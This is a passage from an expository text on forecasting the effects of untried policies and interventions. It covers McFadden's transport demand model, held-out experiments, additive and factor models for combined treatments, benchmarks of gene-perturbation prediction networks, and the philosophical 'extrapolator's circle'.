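Suppose each minute of travel lowers $V$ by 0.05 and each dollar by 0.2. A car trip takes 40 minutes and costs \$4, so $V=-2.8$. A bus trip takes 60 minutes and costs \$2, so $V=-3.4$. The formula gives the car 65% of trips and the bus 35%. A planned train that takes 50 minutes and costs \$3 has $V=-3.1$. Using only information about the preferences of people who had never taken the train, the formula predicts that once it opens, the car will have 44% of trips, the bus 24% and the train 32%.

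The formula also assumes that a new option takes passengers from the car and the bus in proportion to their existing shares, even if it is almost identical to one of them. McFadden illustrated the problem with buses. If half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, the formula predicts that adding an otherwise identical blue bus would leave each option with a third of commuters. But drivers have no reason to switch because of the colour of a bus, so a more sensible forecast is half in cars and a quarter on each bus. A forecaster therefore has to decide in advance whether a train is more like a bus or a car.

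The official forecasts for BART were much too high. According to Access Magazine (2016), the system's own early forecast was 258,500 riders in 1975, about double the 131,400 who rode. McFadden's team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed the 1973 group again in 1975, when the trains were running. McFadden reports in Access Magazine that the official forecast gave BART about 15% of trips to work and his model gave 6.3%, compared with an actual share of 6.2%.

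McFadden adds that the model was partly "right for the wrong reasons". It overestimated how far people would walk to a station, so it understated the importance of reaching stations by car or bus. It also overestimated how many people would keep using buses after BART opened. A planner who trusted the model because its total was right might have built too few parking spaces at the stations.

After McFadden's success with BART, few forecasts for other American rail systems came close to the actual numbers, according to the magazine's editorial comment, even though planners could have used his published methods. The editors suspect that the methods and motives behind those forecasts were at fault, so the failures are weak evidence of how well his model would have done.

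### What a held-out experiment can show

Todd and Wolpin tested their detailed model on held-out data by estimating it without the treated villages' response to the programme. This is a strong test because the villages were randomly assigned. Apart from the programme, treated and control villages should differ only by chance, so a large forecast error points to a fault in the model rather than a difference between the families.

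An ideal Bayesian, who assigns a probability to each model and revises it as evidence arrives, would do best to use every observation and hold none out. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013) accept this in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, but they argue for holding out data because researchers often adjust a model until it fits and then report the fit as though they had specified that model from the start.

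In their paper, a policy maker has run an experiment with one level of school subsidy and wants to predict the effect of another. Two modellers offer rival models and receive rewards according to how well these fit the data. Each model links the effect of the subsidy to the effect of some household characteristic, much as the earlier example linked it to wages. A modeller who sees all the data can drop this link and fit the subsidy's effect directly. This improves the fit, but the estimate is then little more than the difference between the treated and control groups, which the policy maker could calculate without a model.

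If the policy maker instead holds back some outcomes and rewards accurate predictions of the experiment's effect, each modeller does best by reporting what the original model implies. Schorfheide and Wolpin simulated an experiment with 1,000 people, half of them treated, in which the policy maker wanted to predict the effect of doubling the subsidy. Holding back data led to much better predictions than giving the modellers all of it. The best arrangement gave them all the results for one group and none for the other, which is close to what Todd and Wolpin did in Mexico.

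Even so, a good result does not prove that a model is right. In this simulation, an ideal Bayesian with all the data would have favoured the true model only 68% of the time. The experiment also tests each model at only one subsidy level, and two models that agree at that level may disagree at twice that level.

The test also depends on the researchers not letting results they already know influence the model. Todd had co-written a study of the same experiment before the 2003 paper appeared, so the modellers knew about the treated villages' results even though they left them out of the estimation. McFadden's test was stricter here because he set out to forecast demand before the trains ran.

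Researchers who hold out the treated group also cannot estimate the effect of stigma, since only people offered a programme can decline it. Todd and Wolpin suggest that researchers who expect stigma to matter can instead estimate the model from the treated group and test it on the controls. They can then forecast variations of the programme, provided that the stigma stays the same. But this requires an existing programme, so it cannot help with the first forecast.

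### Rust's objections and the replies to them

In the book Rust was reviewing, Wolpin argues that economists learn too little when they avoid theory. Rust largely agrees and gives examples of firms that benefited from structural models. In one, the economists Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair studied a contact-lens company whose best salespeople stopped trying once they reached a ceiling on commission. They used their model to recommend removing the ceiling and lowering the sales quota. The company did so, behaviour changed as predicted, and revenue rose by 9%, or about \$12 million a year.

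In another case, Rust and Sungjin Cho advised a car rental company to keep its cars longer and rent out the older ones at a discount. An experiment raised profits by even more than their model had predicted, though the company did not adopt the policy. But Rust finds few such clear successes in the nearly four decades since Lucas's critique, and he attributes this partly to limits that more effort may not remove.

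One limit is computation. Solving a model of people who plan ahead requires finding the best choice in every situation they might reach, and the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of factors that affect their choices. In the Mexican model, a couple could have no birth, a boy or a girl in each of 30 fertile years, which gives $3^{30}$ possible family histories, or about 200 trillion. Todd and Wolpin limited families to eight children, computed the value of the future at 2,500 sample situations for each period, and approximated the rest with a fitted formula. Such shortcuts make the calculation possible, but a forecast may partly reflect the approximation.

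A more basic limit is identification. Rust cites proofs that different preferences can produce exactly the same choices under current policy. Even if economists assume that people are rational and have accurate expectations, data on choices alone do not reveal how much people care about the future. For example, two models might fit present school attendance equally well, even though one assumes parents plan years ahead and the other assumes they consider only the current year. The models would give different forecasts for a bonus for finishing ninth grade, because parents who ignore the future would not respond until their child reached ninth grade.

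Economists usually resolve this by assuming a particular formula for preferences. Heckman and the economist Salvador Navarro complained that the proofs had encouraged people to believe the whole approach rests on arbitrary formulas. Rust replies that admitting the problem does not make the models useless, since every model is an approximation. He recommends using experiments to eliminate models that predict badly, but warns that many models may remain no matter how many experiments are run.

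Rust also objects that there may be no parameters that stay fixed when policy changes. He again uses the example of stigma. American governments have at times tried to make claiming benefits less respectable, and such a campaign changes the preferences an economist would have estimated beforehand. When the Reagan administration audited people on disability benefits in the 1980s, new applications fell sharply. Rust's own models could explain the full drop only by assuming that the stigma of claiming had increased.

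Heckman answered that economists can model how preferences develop. Rust doubts that anyone knows which deeper quantities would stay constant in such a model. Wolpin conceded part of the point in private comments on the review. He and Michael Keane had forecast the effects of limiting how long people can receive welfare, and he accepted that readers should not believe those forecasts if they think the limit would change the stigma of claiming welfare.

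## Can untried combinations and targets be predicted from the tried ones?

Economists have had few chances to check a forecast of an untried policy, but biologists can check thousands of forecasts at a time by turning chosen genes up or down in living cells and measuring how the cells respond. They still need forecasts because humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, far more than anyone can try. A forecast may be about altering two genes together when researchers have altered them only separately, or about altering a single gene that they have never altered.

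Records of single actions do not determine the effect of a combination, so the forecaster has to assume something about how the actions combine.

### When each action changes its own factor

Suppose a clinic randomly assigns each patient to get a phone call, the offer of a lift, or neither. Attendance is 40% after a call, 30% after the offer of a lift, and 20% with neither. The clinic has never done both for the same patient, and the manager wants to know what attendance would be if it did.

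Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention Generalization*, answer such questions with an interventional factor model. Let $x$ stand for what the clinic records about a patient. Let $\sigma_1$ be 1 if the clinic phones and 0 if not, and let $\sigma_2$ do the same for the lift. The model assumes that the probability of each $x$ is proportional to a product of two unknown positive functions, called factors:

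$$p(x;\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\propto f_1(x;\sigma_1)\,f_2(x;\sigma_2)$$

A call changes only the first factor, and a lift changes only the second. Now multiply the two distributions with one action each and divide by the distribution with neither, leaving out $x$ to save space:

$$\frac{p(1,0)\,p(0,1)}{p(0,0)}\propto\frac{f_1(1)f_2(0)\;f_1(0)f_2(1)}{f_1(0)f_2(0)}=f_1(1)f_2(1)\propto p(1,1)$$

The unknown factors for "no call" and "no lift" cancel, and the distribution for the untried combination is left.

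If the clinic records only attendance, the formula gives attending a weight of 0.4 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.6 and missing the appointment a weight of 0.6 × 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.525. Dividing each weight by their total makes the probabilities sum to one, so predicted attendance with both actions is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.525) = 53.3%. Adding the two effects to the starting rate instead gives 20 + 20 + 10 = 50%.

For a single yes-or-no outcome, the assumption means that a call multiplies the odds of attending by the same number with or without a lift. This is a choice of scale, like the choice between preventing a fixed number and a fixed share of child deaths. A forecaster who carried over the ratio of attendance rates would predict 60%, because a call doubles attendance and a lift raises it by half. The clinic's data fit all three predictions equally well.

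The model is more useful when the records show how each action works. Suppose another clinic records whether patients remember the appointment and whether they have transport. The two are unrelated, and patients attend exactly when both are true. Without a call or a lift, half remember and half have transport, so 25% attend. A call raises the share who remember to 80%, which brings attendance to 40%. A lift raises the share with transport to 90%, which brings attendance to 45%.

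Applied to the records of memory and transport, the formula predicts that 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of patients would attend if they got both a reminder call and a lift. Adding the effects gives 60%, and applying the formula to attendance alone gives 62%. The actions reinforce each other because a reminder doesn't help a patient who cannot get to the clinic. The forecaster can predict this even though no patient has had both, but must assume that a call doesn't affect transport and a lift doesn't affect memory, even when a patient gets both.

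The model allows variables to influence each other in loops, unlike the causal diagrams in earlier sections. This suits cells, where genes regulate one another and researchers often get only one snapshot of the result.

### How many experiments are enough?

If ten yes-or-no actions each have their own factor, 11 experiments are enough to predict all 1,024 combinations. One experiment uses no action, and the others use one action each. But if two actions share a factor, researchers have to try them together.

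Suppose the first clinic also sends letters. Letters and calls share a factor, because patients who have had a letter may ignore the phone, and calls and lifts share another. With $\sigma_1$ now for the letter, $\sigma_2$ for the call and $\sigma_3$ for the lift, the model is

$$p(x;\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\sigma_3)\propto f_1(x;\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\,f_2(x;\sigma_2,\sigma_3)$$

The clinic has to try every combination of letter and call without a lift, and every combination of call and lift without a letter. That makes six of the eight possible combinations. It can then predict what all three actions would do together:

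$$p(1,1,1)\propto\frac{p(1,1,0)\,p(0,1,1)}{p(0,1,0)}$$

A similar formula gives the effect of the other untried combination, a letter and a lift without a call. If letters and lifts also shared a factor, the clinic would need data on all seven other combinations to predict the effect of all three actions. If all three actions shared a single factor, the clinic would have to try them together.

Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues show that formulas of this kind work only if every combination of actions within a factor occurs somewhere in the data. Overlap is therefore still needed, but for the smaller combinations inside each factor rather than for whole combinations of actions. The formulas also require any result possible under one combination to be possible under all of them. If nobody had attended without a reminder, the prediction for a call and a lift would involve dividing by zero.

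Enough data to make a prediction may be too little to test its assumptions. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues point out that experiments with single actions can identify the whole model but cannot show that the actions have separate factors. The clinic could test this for calls and lifts by giving both to a few patients, but then the combination would no longer be untried. With many actions, a researcher can test some pairs and use the results to judge whether to trust the predictions for the rest, assuming that the tested pairs resemble the others.

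They tried the method on two biological networks, one of 11 signalling molecules and one of ten genes in the bacterium *E. coli*. Neither source had the results for combinations that the test needed, so they trained simulators on the available data and treated the simulators' output as the truth. For the *E. coli* network, each method learned from 11 experiments, with at most one gene altered in each, and had to predict the effect of altering each of the 45 possible pairs of genes.

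Methods did best when their assumptions matched those of the simulator. A standard machine-learning program with no structural knowledge also did surprisingly well on the *E. coli* network, where its predictions nearly matched those of a linear regression. It did worse on the signalling network, where the effects were further from additive and structural knowledge helped most.

### Additive effects with hidden causes

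Sometimes a combination of treatments occurs often, but nobody has ever assigned it in an experiment. A company may email its most loyal customers and show advertisements to people already interested in a product. Many customers get both, but their spending also reflects loyalty and interest, neither of which the company records. The company can afford to randomise emails or advertisements separately, but not every combination of the two.

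Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025), in *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models*, prove that these separate experiments can be enough. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the email and the advertisement, $C_1$ and $C_2$ the hidden loyalty and interest, and $Y$ the customer's spending. The main assumption is that

$$Y=f_1(A_1,C_1)+f_2(A_2,C_2)+U$$

where $U$ is chance. Each function can have any shape, but the two contributions must add up. Each hidden trait may influence only its own action and the outcome. For two actions, the proof leads to this formula:

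$$E[Y\mid do(a_1,a_2)]=E[Y\mid do(a_1),a_2]+E[Y\mid a_1,do(a_2)]-E[Y\mid a_1,a_2]$$

Suppose customers who ordinarily get both the email and the advertisement spend \$100 on average. When the company sends emails at random, those who get one and happen to see the advertisement spend \$80. The \$20 difference reflected the loyalty of the people the company usually emails. When it shows advertisements at random, those who see one and happen to get the email spend \$85, so \$15 reflected prior interest. If the company gave everybody both, average spending would be 80 + 85 − 100 = \$65.

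The calculation fails if loyalty also affects who sees the advertisement, or if loyalty and interest reinforce each other's influence on spending. The company can partly check for these problems if it chooses the recipients of emails and advertisements separately, because the model then implies the same \$20 gap among customers who did not see the advertisement. A different gap would be evidence against the model, but an equal one would not prove it.

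The last term of the formula requires records of customers who got both, so Kekić and colleagues assume that the same combinations of actions can occur in ordinary practice and in every experiment. Their theorem therefore predicts the effect of imposing a combination that already appears in the data, whereas the factor model can predict the effect of one that does not.

They also show that some such restriction on the model is necessary. Their counterexample fits a case with two drugs, in which half of patients have a hidden trait and doctors give drug 1 to exactly those patients. Half of the patients on drug 1 also get drug 2. Recovery requires the trait, drug 2 and some luck, and nobody knows whether it also requires drug 1.

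Experiments on one drug at a time cannot show which version of the story is true. If researchers withhold drug 1, doctors don't prescribe drug 2 either. If researchers give everybody drug 2, the only patients without drug 1 are those who lack the trait, and they cannot recover anyway. But if everybody got drug 2 and nobody got drug 1, 25% would recover in one version and none in the other, assuming that half of the patients who could recover have the necessary luck.

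An analyst who doubts that all the effects are additive can weaken that assumption by running experiments that set some treatments together. Suppose a company has five advertising channels and suspects that the first two interact. It can run one experiment that sets those two together and three that set the others separately. Kekić and colleagues prove that these four experiments are enough to predict untried combinations if the contributions of the four groups are additive. The result allows hidden traits to affect both channels in the first group.

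In 100 simulated systems with five actions each, the method's errors were close to those of a model trained directly on joint experiments. But the method needed more than ten times as much data to reach similar accuracy. The simulated effects were additive by design, so these results do not show how often real effects are additive. Kekić and colleagues warn that in ecology, threats to a species often do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, so additive models have underestimated the risk of extinction.

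### Predicting pairs of genes

Biologists have tested additivity directly. Cells make RNA copies of the genes they are using, so researchers can measure a gene's activity, or expression, by counting its RNA. They can also use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn a chosen gene up or down, which they call a perturbation. Each perturbation may change the expression of thousands of other genes.

Several groups have trained deep neural networks to predict these changes for untried perturbations. Some of the networks are foundation models, which learn general patterns from millions of cells before researchers adapt them to a particular task. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other networks against much simpler rules.

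Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took their data on pairs from an experiment on K562 cells, a human leukaemia cell line. The experiment had increased the expression of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes. They adapted each network using all 100 single perturbations and 62 of the pairs, then had it predict the effects of the other 62. They repeated this five times with different random splits of the pairs.

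The main rival was a rule that adds the separate effects:

$$\hat y_{AB}=y_A+y_B-y_{\varnothing}$$

Here $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the average expression levels after altering each gene alone, and $y_{\varnothing}$ are the levels in unaltered cells. All are logarithms, so adding effects is the same as multiplying the changes in expression. If altering one gene doubles the expression of a third gene, and altering another triples it, the rule predicts that altering both raises it sixfold. The formula for calls and lifts has the same form after taking logarithms, but that formula applies to probabilities rather than average expression.

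Every network had a substantially larger error than this rule on the 1,000 most highly expressed genes, even though the rule used no data on pairs. The result held for other measures of error and other selections of genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also asked the networks' developers to check the code, which makes it less likely that the networks were used incorrectly.

Addition does well on average because most effects do nearly add up. The 124 pairs and 1,000 measured genes give 124,000 places where an interaction could appear, meaning a combined effect that differs from the sum by more than chance would explain. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions, or about 4%, using a threshold at which roughly one in 20 detections should be a false alarm. They sorted the interactions by comparing the combined effect with the separate ones:

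| Type of interaction | Example, if each gene alone raises log expression by 1 | Share of all 124,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Buffering | Both together raise it by 1.2, less than the sum | 2.3% |
| Synergistic | Both together raise it by 3, more than the sum | 0.6% |
| Opposite | Both together lower it | 0% |

In the remaining interactions, the separate effects pointed in different directions.

The additive rule misses every interaction by definition, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also compared the networks with a rule that always predicts no change. That rule can find buffering interactions, because a prediction of no change falls short of the sum whenever the separate effects are large. None of the networks found interactions better than this rule did. They mostly predicted buffering. They seldom predicted synergy, and were right even less often when they did.

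One reason was that the networks responded too little to the choice of genes. For most measured genes, three of the foundation models gave the same prediction for every perturbation. Many of the networks' strongest predicted interactions involved the same two haemoglobin genes. Most of the networks predicted almost no change in these genes, even though the separate perturbations had large effects on them.

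Simple addition therefore predicts most measurements well, but it is useless for finding surprising combinations, and the networks did not solve this problem. The networks were trained on 62 pairs, which may have been too few to learn how genes interact, so the result does not rule out success with more data.

### Predicting genes that nobody has altered

An untried gene is harder to predict than an untried pair whose genes were each tried alone, because there are no separate effects to add. The prediction requires other information about which tried genes the untried gene resembles.

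GEARS, one of the networks in the comparison, takes this information from the Gene Ontology, a database in which curators record what each gene does and which processes it takes part in. If an untried gene shares many annotations with tried ones, GEARS can base its prediction on the effects of those tried genes. The foundation models are supposed to have learned relationships between genes from the cells they were trained on earlier.

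Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested such predictions on three data sets from K562 cells and RPE1 cells, a line that originally came from the human retina. One rival to the networks was the average result of all the perturbations in the training data, which gives every untried gene the same prediction. Another was a linear model:

$$Y\approx GWP^{T}+b$$

Here $Y$ contains the expression of every measured gene after every perturbation, and $b$ is the average for each measured gene. The model describes each measured gene by a short list of numbers in $G$ and each altered gene by another list in $P$. A table of weights $W$, estimated from the data, connects the two. Predicting the effect of altering an untried gene requires only a list for that gene in $P$, so the prediction depends on where that list comes from.

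None of the networks consistently beat either the average or the linear model, in which both sets of lists came from the training data. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gave the linear model the Gene Ontology information that GEARS uses, it predicted at least as well as GEARS, so the network's greater complexity had not improved the predictions.

The best lists came from other perturbation experiments. To predict the effects of altering genes in RPE1 cells, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues described each gene by the effects of altering it in K562 cells. They did the reverse for one of the two K562 data sets, and for the other they used a separate K562 experiment. This approach consistently beat all the others, and it was more accurate for genes that were more similar in the two cell lines.

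Measurements of interventions were therefore more useful than curated annotations. But these predictions were also easier, because the genes were untried only in the target data. In most cases the method was transferring the effects of a known intervention to a new setting, as the clinic would with another town's trial of phone calls. A gene that nobody has altered anywhere would have no such measurements.

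The annotations may have been weak because they leave out much of what a causal diagram would contain. For example, two genes can take part in the same process while one speeds it up and the other slows it down. Knowing that both are involved is not enough to predict whether altering them will have similar or opposite effects.

The foundation models had a different problem, because they first learned from collections of unaltered cells. Such data show which genes rise and fall together, but two genes can do so either because one controls the other or because a third controls both. Developers have credited these models with an implicit understanding of biology, as Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*. In the 2025 comparison, this earlier learning was only slightly more useful than assigning each gene a random list of numbers.

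That comparison used only four data sets, and some of its perturbations may not have altered their target gene. Other groups have since tested more data sets and models.

### Why the average looks like a good forecast

Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, examined ten data sets and found an explanation for why the simple rules do so well. They tested GEARS, the foundation model scGPT and a third network, CPA, which cannot distinguish one untried gene from another. The usual score is the correlation between predicted and observed changes, both measured relative to unaltered cells. On this score, the average of all altered cells beat all three networks at predicting the effects of altering untried single genes in every data set.

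The average does well because many perturbations have similar effects. Altering almost any important gene may put a cell under stress or stop it from dividing. In the RPE1 data, for example, 46% of altered cells were in the first phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of unaltered ones. A prediction based on these shared effects will be partly right for any gene, even without information specific to that gene.

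The choice of genes can strengthen the effect. One widely used data set contains only genes that affect a particular structure in the cell, so perturbing them produces especially similar changes. Viñas Torné and colleagues measured how closely the change after each perturbation matched the average change, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The widely used data set scored 0.76, while a genome-wide screen of K562 cells scored 0.32. Across the ten data sets, the networks appeared to perform better when this score was higher, with a correlation of 0.95 for GEARS and 0.91 for scGPT.

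To remove this advantage, Viñas Torné and colleagues measured changes from the average altered cell, so that a forecast is scored only on what is specific to the gene. All the methods scored poorly on untried single genes, though scGPT did slightly better than the others. For pairs in which neither gene had appeared in training, only GEARS and scGPT avoided a negative correlation with the observed changes.

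Some evidence suggested that scGPT had learned more than the average response. In the K562 screen, Viñas Torné and colleagues used its predictions to sort untried genes by whether altering them would make the cell's chromosomes unstable. Given one gene of each kind, the predictions ranked them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No other method did much better than chance. scGPT was also relatively good at predicting the effects of altering genes that help cells build proteins. Many of these effects are strong and similar, so data on some of the genes help predict the effects of the rest.

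These successes are modest, but they could help a biologist choose which genes to test first. They also show that a forecast can identify the broad kind of effect while getting most of the details wrong.

### New models and unseen types of cell

One model looks somewhat better in a larger comparison. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, tested 13 methods on 25 data sets using 24 measures of accuracy. PerturbNet, a neural network that neither of the 2025 comparisons had included, did best at recovering which genes change their expression, both for untried single genes and for untried combinations.

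The ranking of methods depended on the measure. When Li and colleagues compared predicted and observed expression directly, most correlations for untried single genes were above 0.95. Altering one gene leaves most of a cell's expression unchanged, so a forecast that describes an unaltered cell will score well. On this measure, the perturbations with the smallest effects looked the easiest to predict. When Li and colleagues compared only the changes in expression, perturbations with large effects were easier to predict because their signal stood out from the noise.

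The newer results confirm that the networks' predictions vary too little. Foundation models adapted to perturbation data had this problem, and scGPT's predictions moved closer to the average the longer it trained. These models also underestimated synergy between genes, so a researcher looking for two drug targets that work unusually well together would get little help from them and might wrongly discard a good pair.

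The Virtual Cell Challenge, a public competition that began in 2025, has made such tests more standard. It has attracted many teams and encouraged the development of shared software for scoring predictions. Li and colleagues included its training data, which cover 150 perturbations in about 221,000 cells. They describe the signals in these data as strong, with many perturbations changing the expression of more than 500 genes, which makes it easier to tell good predictions from bad ones.

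Li and colleagues also tested whether models could predict the effect of a known treatment on a cell type missing from the training data. The treatments included drugs and immune signals, and the cells included several types of human immune cell. No method succeeded consistently. Predictions tended to be worse when the new cell type differed more from those in the training data.

Selection diagrams are meant for this problem, and the two cell lines in the earlier studies show how one could help. RPE1 cells have a working p53 protein and tend to stop dividing when their chromosomes are abnormal. K562 cells lack it and are less able to stop. An analyst who knew this could mark the mechanism linking damaged chromosomes to cell division as differing between the lines, and carry over results that don't depend on it. The models in these comparisons had to infer any such difference from expression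 data.

### Learning the causal model along with the forecast

The networks' failures in these comparisons show that annotations and large collections of unaltered cells were poor replacements for the knowledge that the theorems about transport or factor models require. They do not show that the theorems are of little use in biology, because none of the networks started from a correct causal diagram, and nobody has a complete one for a human cell.

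One alternative is to learn a causal diagram from perturbation data. Even with a good diagram, though, a forecaster needs to know which mechanisms a new action changes. A chemist may know the structure and dose of a new drug but not which genes it affects. Schneider, Lorch and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling*, developed a method that learns both parts together. It makes a prediction in three steps:

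1. From the features of the drug, such as its dose or chemical properties, estimate how likely it is to act directly on each gene, and in what way.
2. Change the equations of those genes in the causal model, leaving the others as they were.
3. Compute the resulting expression of all the genes.

In simulations, the method predicted the effects of new perturbations about as well as networks with no causal structure, but its causal structure made the predictions easier to explain. When the simulated effects were nonlinear, it also identified the causal diagram and each perturbation's direct targets better than most other causal methods.

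Schneider and colleagues also tested their method on real measurements of cells treated with drugs, where it predicted the changes in a selection of genes more accurately than the rival methods. But the perturbations it had to predict were new doses of drugs, which are easier than new drugs because the method can learn a drug's targets from its other doses. For a new drug, it would have to infer the targets from the drug's features, which it could do only if drugs with similar features in the training data also had similar targets.

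## Does supplying the structure require knowing the answer already?

Every forecast so far has depended on something the forecaster knew from outside the data. Cinelli and Pearl assumed that vitamin A saves the same share of at-risk children in Nepal as in Indonesia, and Todd and Wolpin assumed that parents treat a school payment like any other money. Such an assumption has to be true of the people in the forecast. But a forecaster who knows enough about those people to be sure of it may also know enough to work out the effect without the earlier result. Philosophers of science call this objection the extrapolator's circle. If it is right, causal structure is a poor substitute for missing data, because only someone who already had the answer could supply the structure.

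### The argument

The objection began as a criticism of animal experiments. LaFollette and Shanks (1996), in *Causal Disanalogy I*, examined the standard reason for doing them, which is that animals can serve as causal models of human disease. The philosopher Daniel Steel named the circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from moulds that spoil food. It causes cancer in rats, and researchers wanted to know whether it does the same in humans, but they could not ethically feed it to people to find out. Applied to this case, the argument runs as follows:

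1. The rat experiments support a conclusion about humans only if aflatoxin works in humans as it does in rats, at least in the respects that matter for cancer.
2. Researchers can establish this only by finding out how aflatoxin works in humans.
3. Researchers who know how aflatoxin works in humans already know whether it gives them cancer.
4. Therefore, researchers who are in a position to rely on the rat experiments do not need them.

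Premise 1 is hard to deny here, because experiments did not find that aflatoxins cause cancer in mice. Researchers who assumed that humans resemble the laboratory animal would get one answer from rats and the opposite answer from mice. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, that assuming similarity until someone finds a difference also has a perverse result. Researchers may extrapolate more freely between two species when they know less about them, because they know of fewer differences.

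### Comparing only the stages that might differ

Steel rejects premise 2. He thinks researchers can establish that rats and humans are similar enough while knowing only part of what happens in humans. In his method, comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, stage by stage. They then compare the animal with humans only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ in a way that would affect the conclusion.

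For aflatoxin the comparison went like this:

1. The body first converts aflatoxin into another compound. Mice, rats and humans all do this, and mice do it faster.
2. The body then tries to make the new compound harmless. Mice are extremely good at this, but rats and humans are not.
3. In rats, the compound attaches itself to the DNA of liver cells.
4. Those cells then suffer one particular mutation unusually often. Researchers found the same mutation in human cells in the laboratory.
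5. The mutation also appeared in cancer-promoting genes in rats that had received aflatoxin, but not in the other rats.

Steel concludes that the rat is a better guide than the mouse to aflatoxin's effects in humans. Reaching that conclusion did not require tracing the whole process in humans, from ingestion to tumour.

The later stages are especially informative. If aflatoxin can cause cancer only by damaging DNA, an earlier difference between rats and humans matters only if it changes the damage. Researchers can therefore check the damage and skip some of the stages before it. Steel sets two conditions for this shortcut, as Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021) explain in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*. Every route from the poison to the cancer must pass through the late stage, and any important earlier difference must leave a recognisable mark there.

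The method relies on background knowledge to pick out the stages to check. Toxicologists knew that how a body processes a compound often determines whether the compound causes cancer. Experiments had also shown that aflatoxin's effects varied between species with how each species processed it. For the stages they did not check, researchers relied on what biologists had learned about related mechanisms in related organisms. All of this knowledge required a mature science of how bodies process poisons, but not a human trial of aflatoxin.

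Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that Steel has not escaped the circle. They argue that researchers compared the stages by studying human material, and that a human study makes the rodent study redundant. But the human studies showed only what happens to the compound and to DNA in human cells, so the rats were still needed as evidence that this damage goes on to produce tumours. Howick and colleagues also complain that one of the studies used only samples of human blood. That is a good reason for caution, but it is also a reason to think that researchers still needed the rats.

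A weaker point in the example is that it compares human cells in a dish with cells in living rats. Trott notes that the human cells showed more DNA damage of this kind than the rat cells, which might suggest that the rat result is a lower limit for humans. But the difference may be due to the dish rather than the species.

### Mechanisms that nobody noticed

The circle is one of four problems that Howick and colleagues raise for forecasts based on mechanisms. Another is that researchers often miss part of the mechanism. Doctors once expected drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to prevent sudden death after a heart attack. A trial assigned 1,827 patients to one of three such drugs or a placebo. Researchers stopped the drugs after ten months because 4.5% of the patients on two of them had died of an irregular heartbeat or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% on the placebo. The drugs had set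 off a second mechanism that nobody suspected. Steel's shortcut would have failed here too, because checking that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats would not have revealed a mechanism that bypassed those heartbeats.

The remaining two problems arise even when researchers have identified a mechanism correctly. First, they usually study mechanisms under tight laboratory control, and the results may not hold elsewhere. In the laboratory, the herbal remedy St John's wort stimulates enzymes that break down about half of known drugs and many steroids, yet a clinical study suggested that it does not lower people's levels of certain steroids. Second, mechanisms can behave paradoxically. Epilepsy drugs, for example, can both prevent and cause seizures.

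Pérez-González and Iranzo argue that these problems are serious for justifying an extrapolation but much less so for knowing when to refuse one. Researchers can justify an extrapolation only if they know that the two mechanisms are alike at all or most of the stages where they might differ, but they can refuse it after finding just one difference that matters. Unnoticed mechanisms could still make the extrapolation valid only by cancelling that difference exactly, which is unlikely.

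In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a nutrition programme gave food, health care and advice to mothers and young children, and severe malnutrition among the youngest children fell by at least a third. A similar programme in Bangladesh achieved little. Families often used the food to replace what they would have eaten anyway or gave it to other relatives. The programme also aimed its advice at mothers, although men did the shopping and mothers-in-law often ran the household. A planner who knew that mothers did not control the family's food could have predicted trouble without knowing anything else about nutrition in Bangladesh.

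The medical examples that Howick and colleagues accept are partly of this kind. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have weaker livers, so Howick and colleagues think doctors should have foreseen the danger. They also give an example in which knowing the mechanism supports a treatment. Aspirin helps people whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those whose artery burst, and a brain scan shows which kind of stroke a patient has had.

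Pérez-González and Iranzo's asymmetry seems right, but it offers limited help to a forecaster. Finding a relevant difference shows only that the earlier result is no basis for a prediction. The action might still work in the new place, perhaps better than before. Pérez-González and Iranzo also hold that a difference blocks the extrapolation even when the forecaster understands it in detail, which is stricter than necessary. An analyst who knows that a second town has older patients can adjust for age with a transport formula. Cases in which similar mechanisms justified an extrapolation come mostly from animal research, and Steel admitted that he had found none in the social sciences.

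### Explaining an effect and predicting one

The aflatoxin case was also easier than a forecast because people had already eaten the poison and some of them had developed liver cancer. The cancer was more common among people with more exposure, even after researchers allowed for hepatitis B, a virus that also causes liver cancer and was widespread in the same populations. Researchers wanted to know whether aflatoxin had caused existing cancers, which Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, calls attributive extrapolation. Governments usually need predictive extrapolation, where nobody in the target population has yet experienced the policy.

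He illustrates the difference with insecticide-treated bed nets. Suppose a programme gave out free nets in one region and malaria fell. The mechanism is $X \to Z \to Y$, where $X$ is the number of nets handed out, $Z$ is the number that people hang up properly and $Y$ is malaria infection. In some places people use the nets for fishing instead. A health ministry wants to know whether the programme would work in a second region, where nobody has ever had a net.

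The second region's records cover no use of nets, so the ministry cannot learn this from them, just as the clinic's log could not show what a home visit would do. Looking at a late stage of the mechanism does not help either, since no net has yet affected it. Records of similar past programmes might help, but the ministry would have to assume that people would respond to nets as they did to those programmes.

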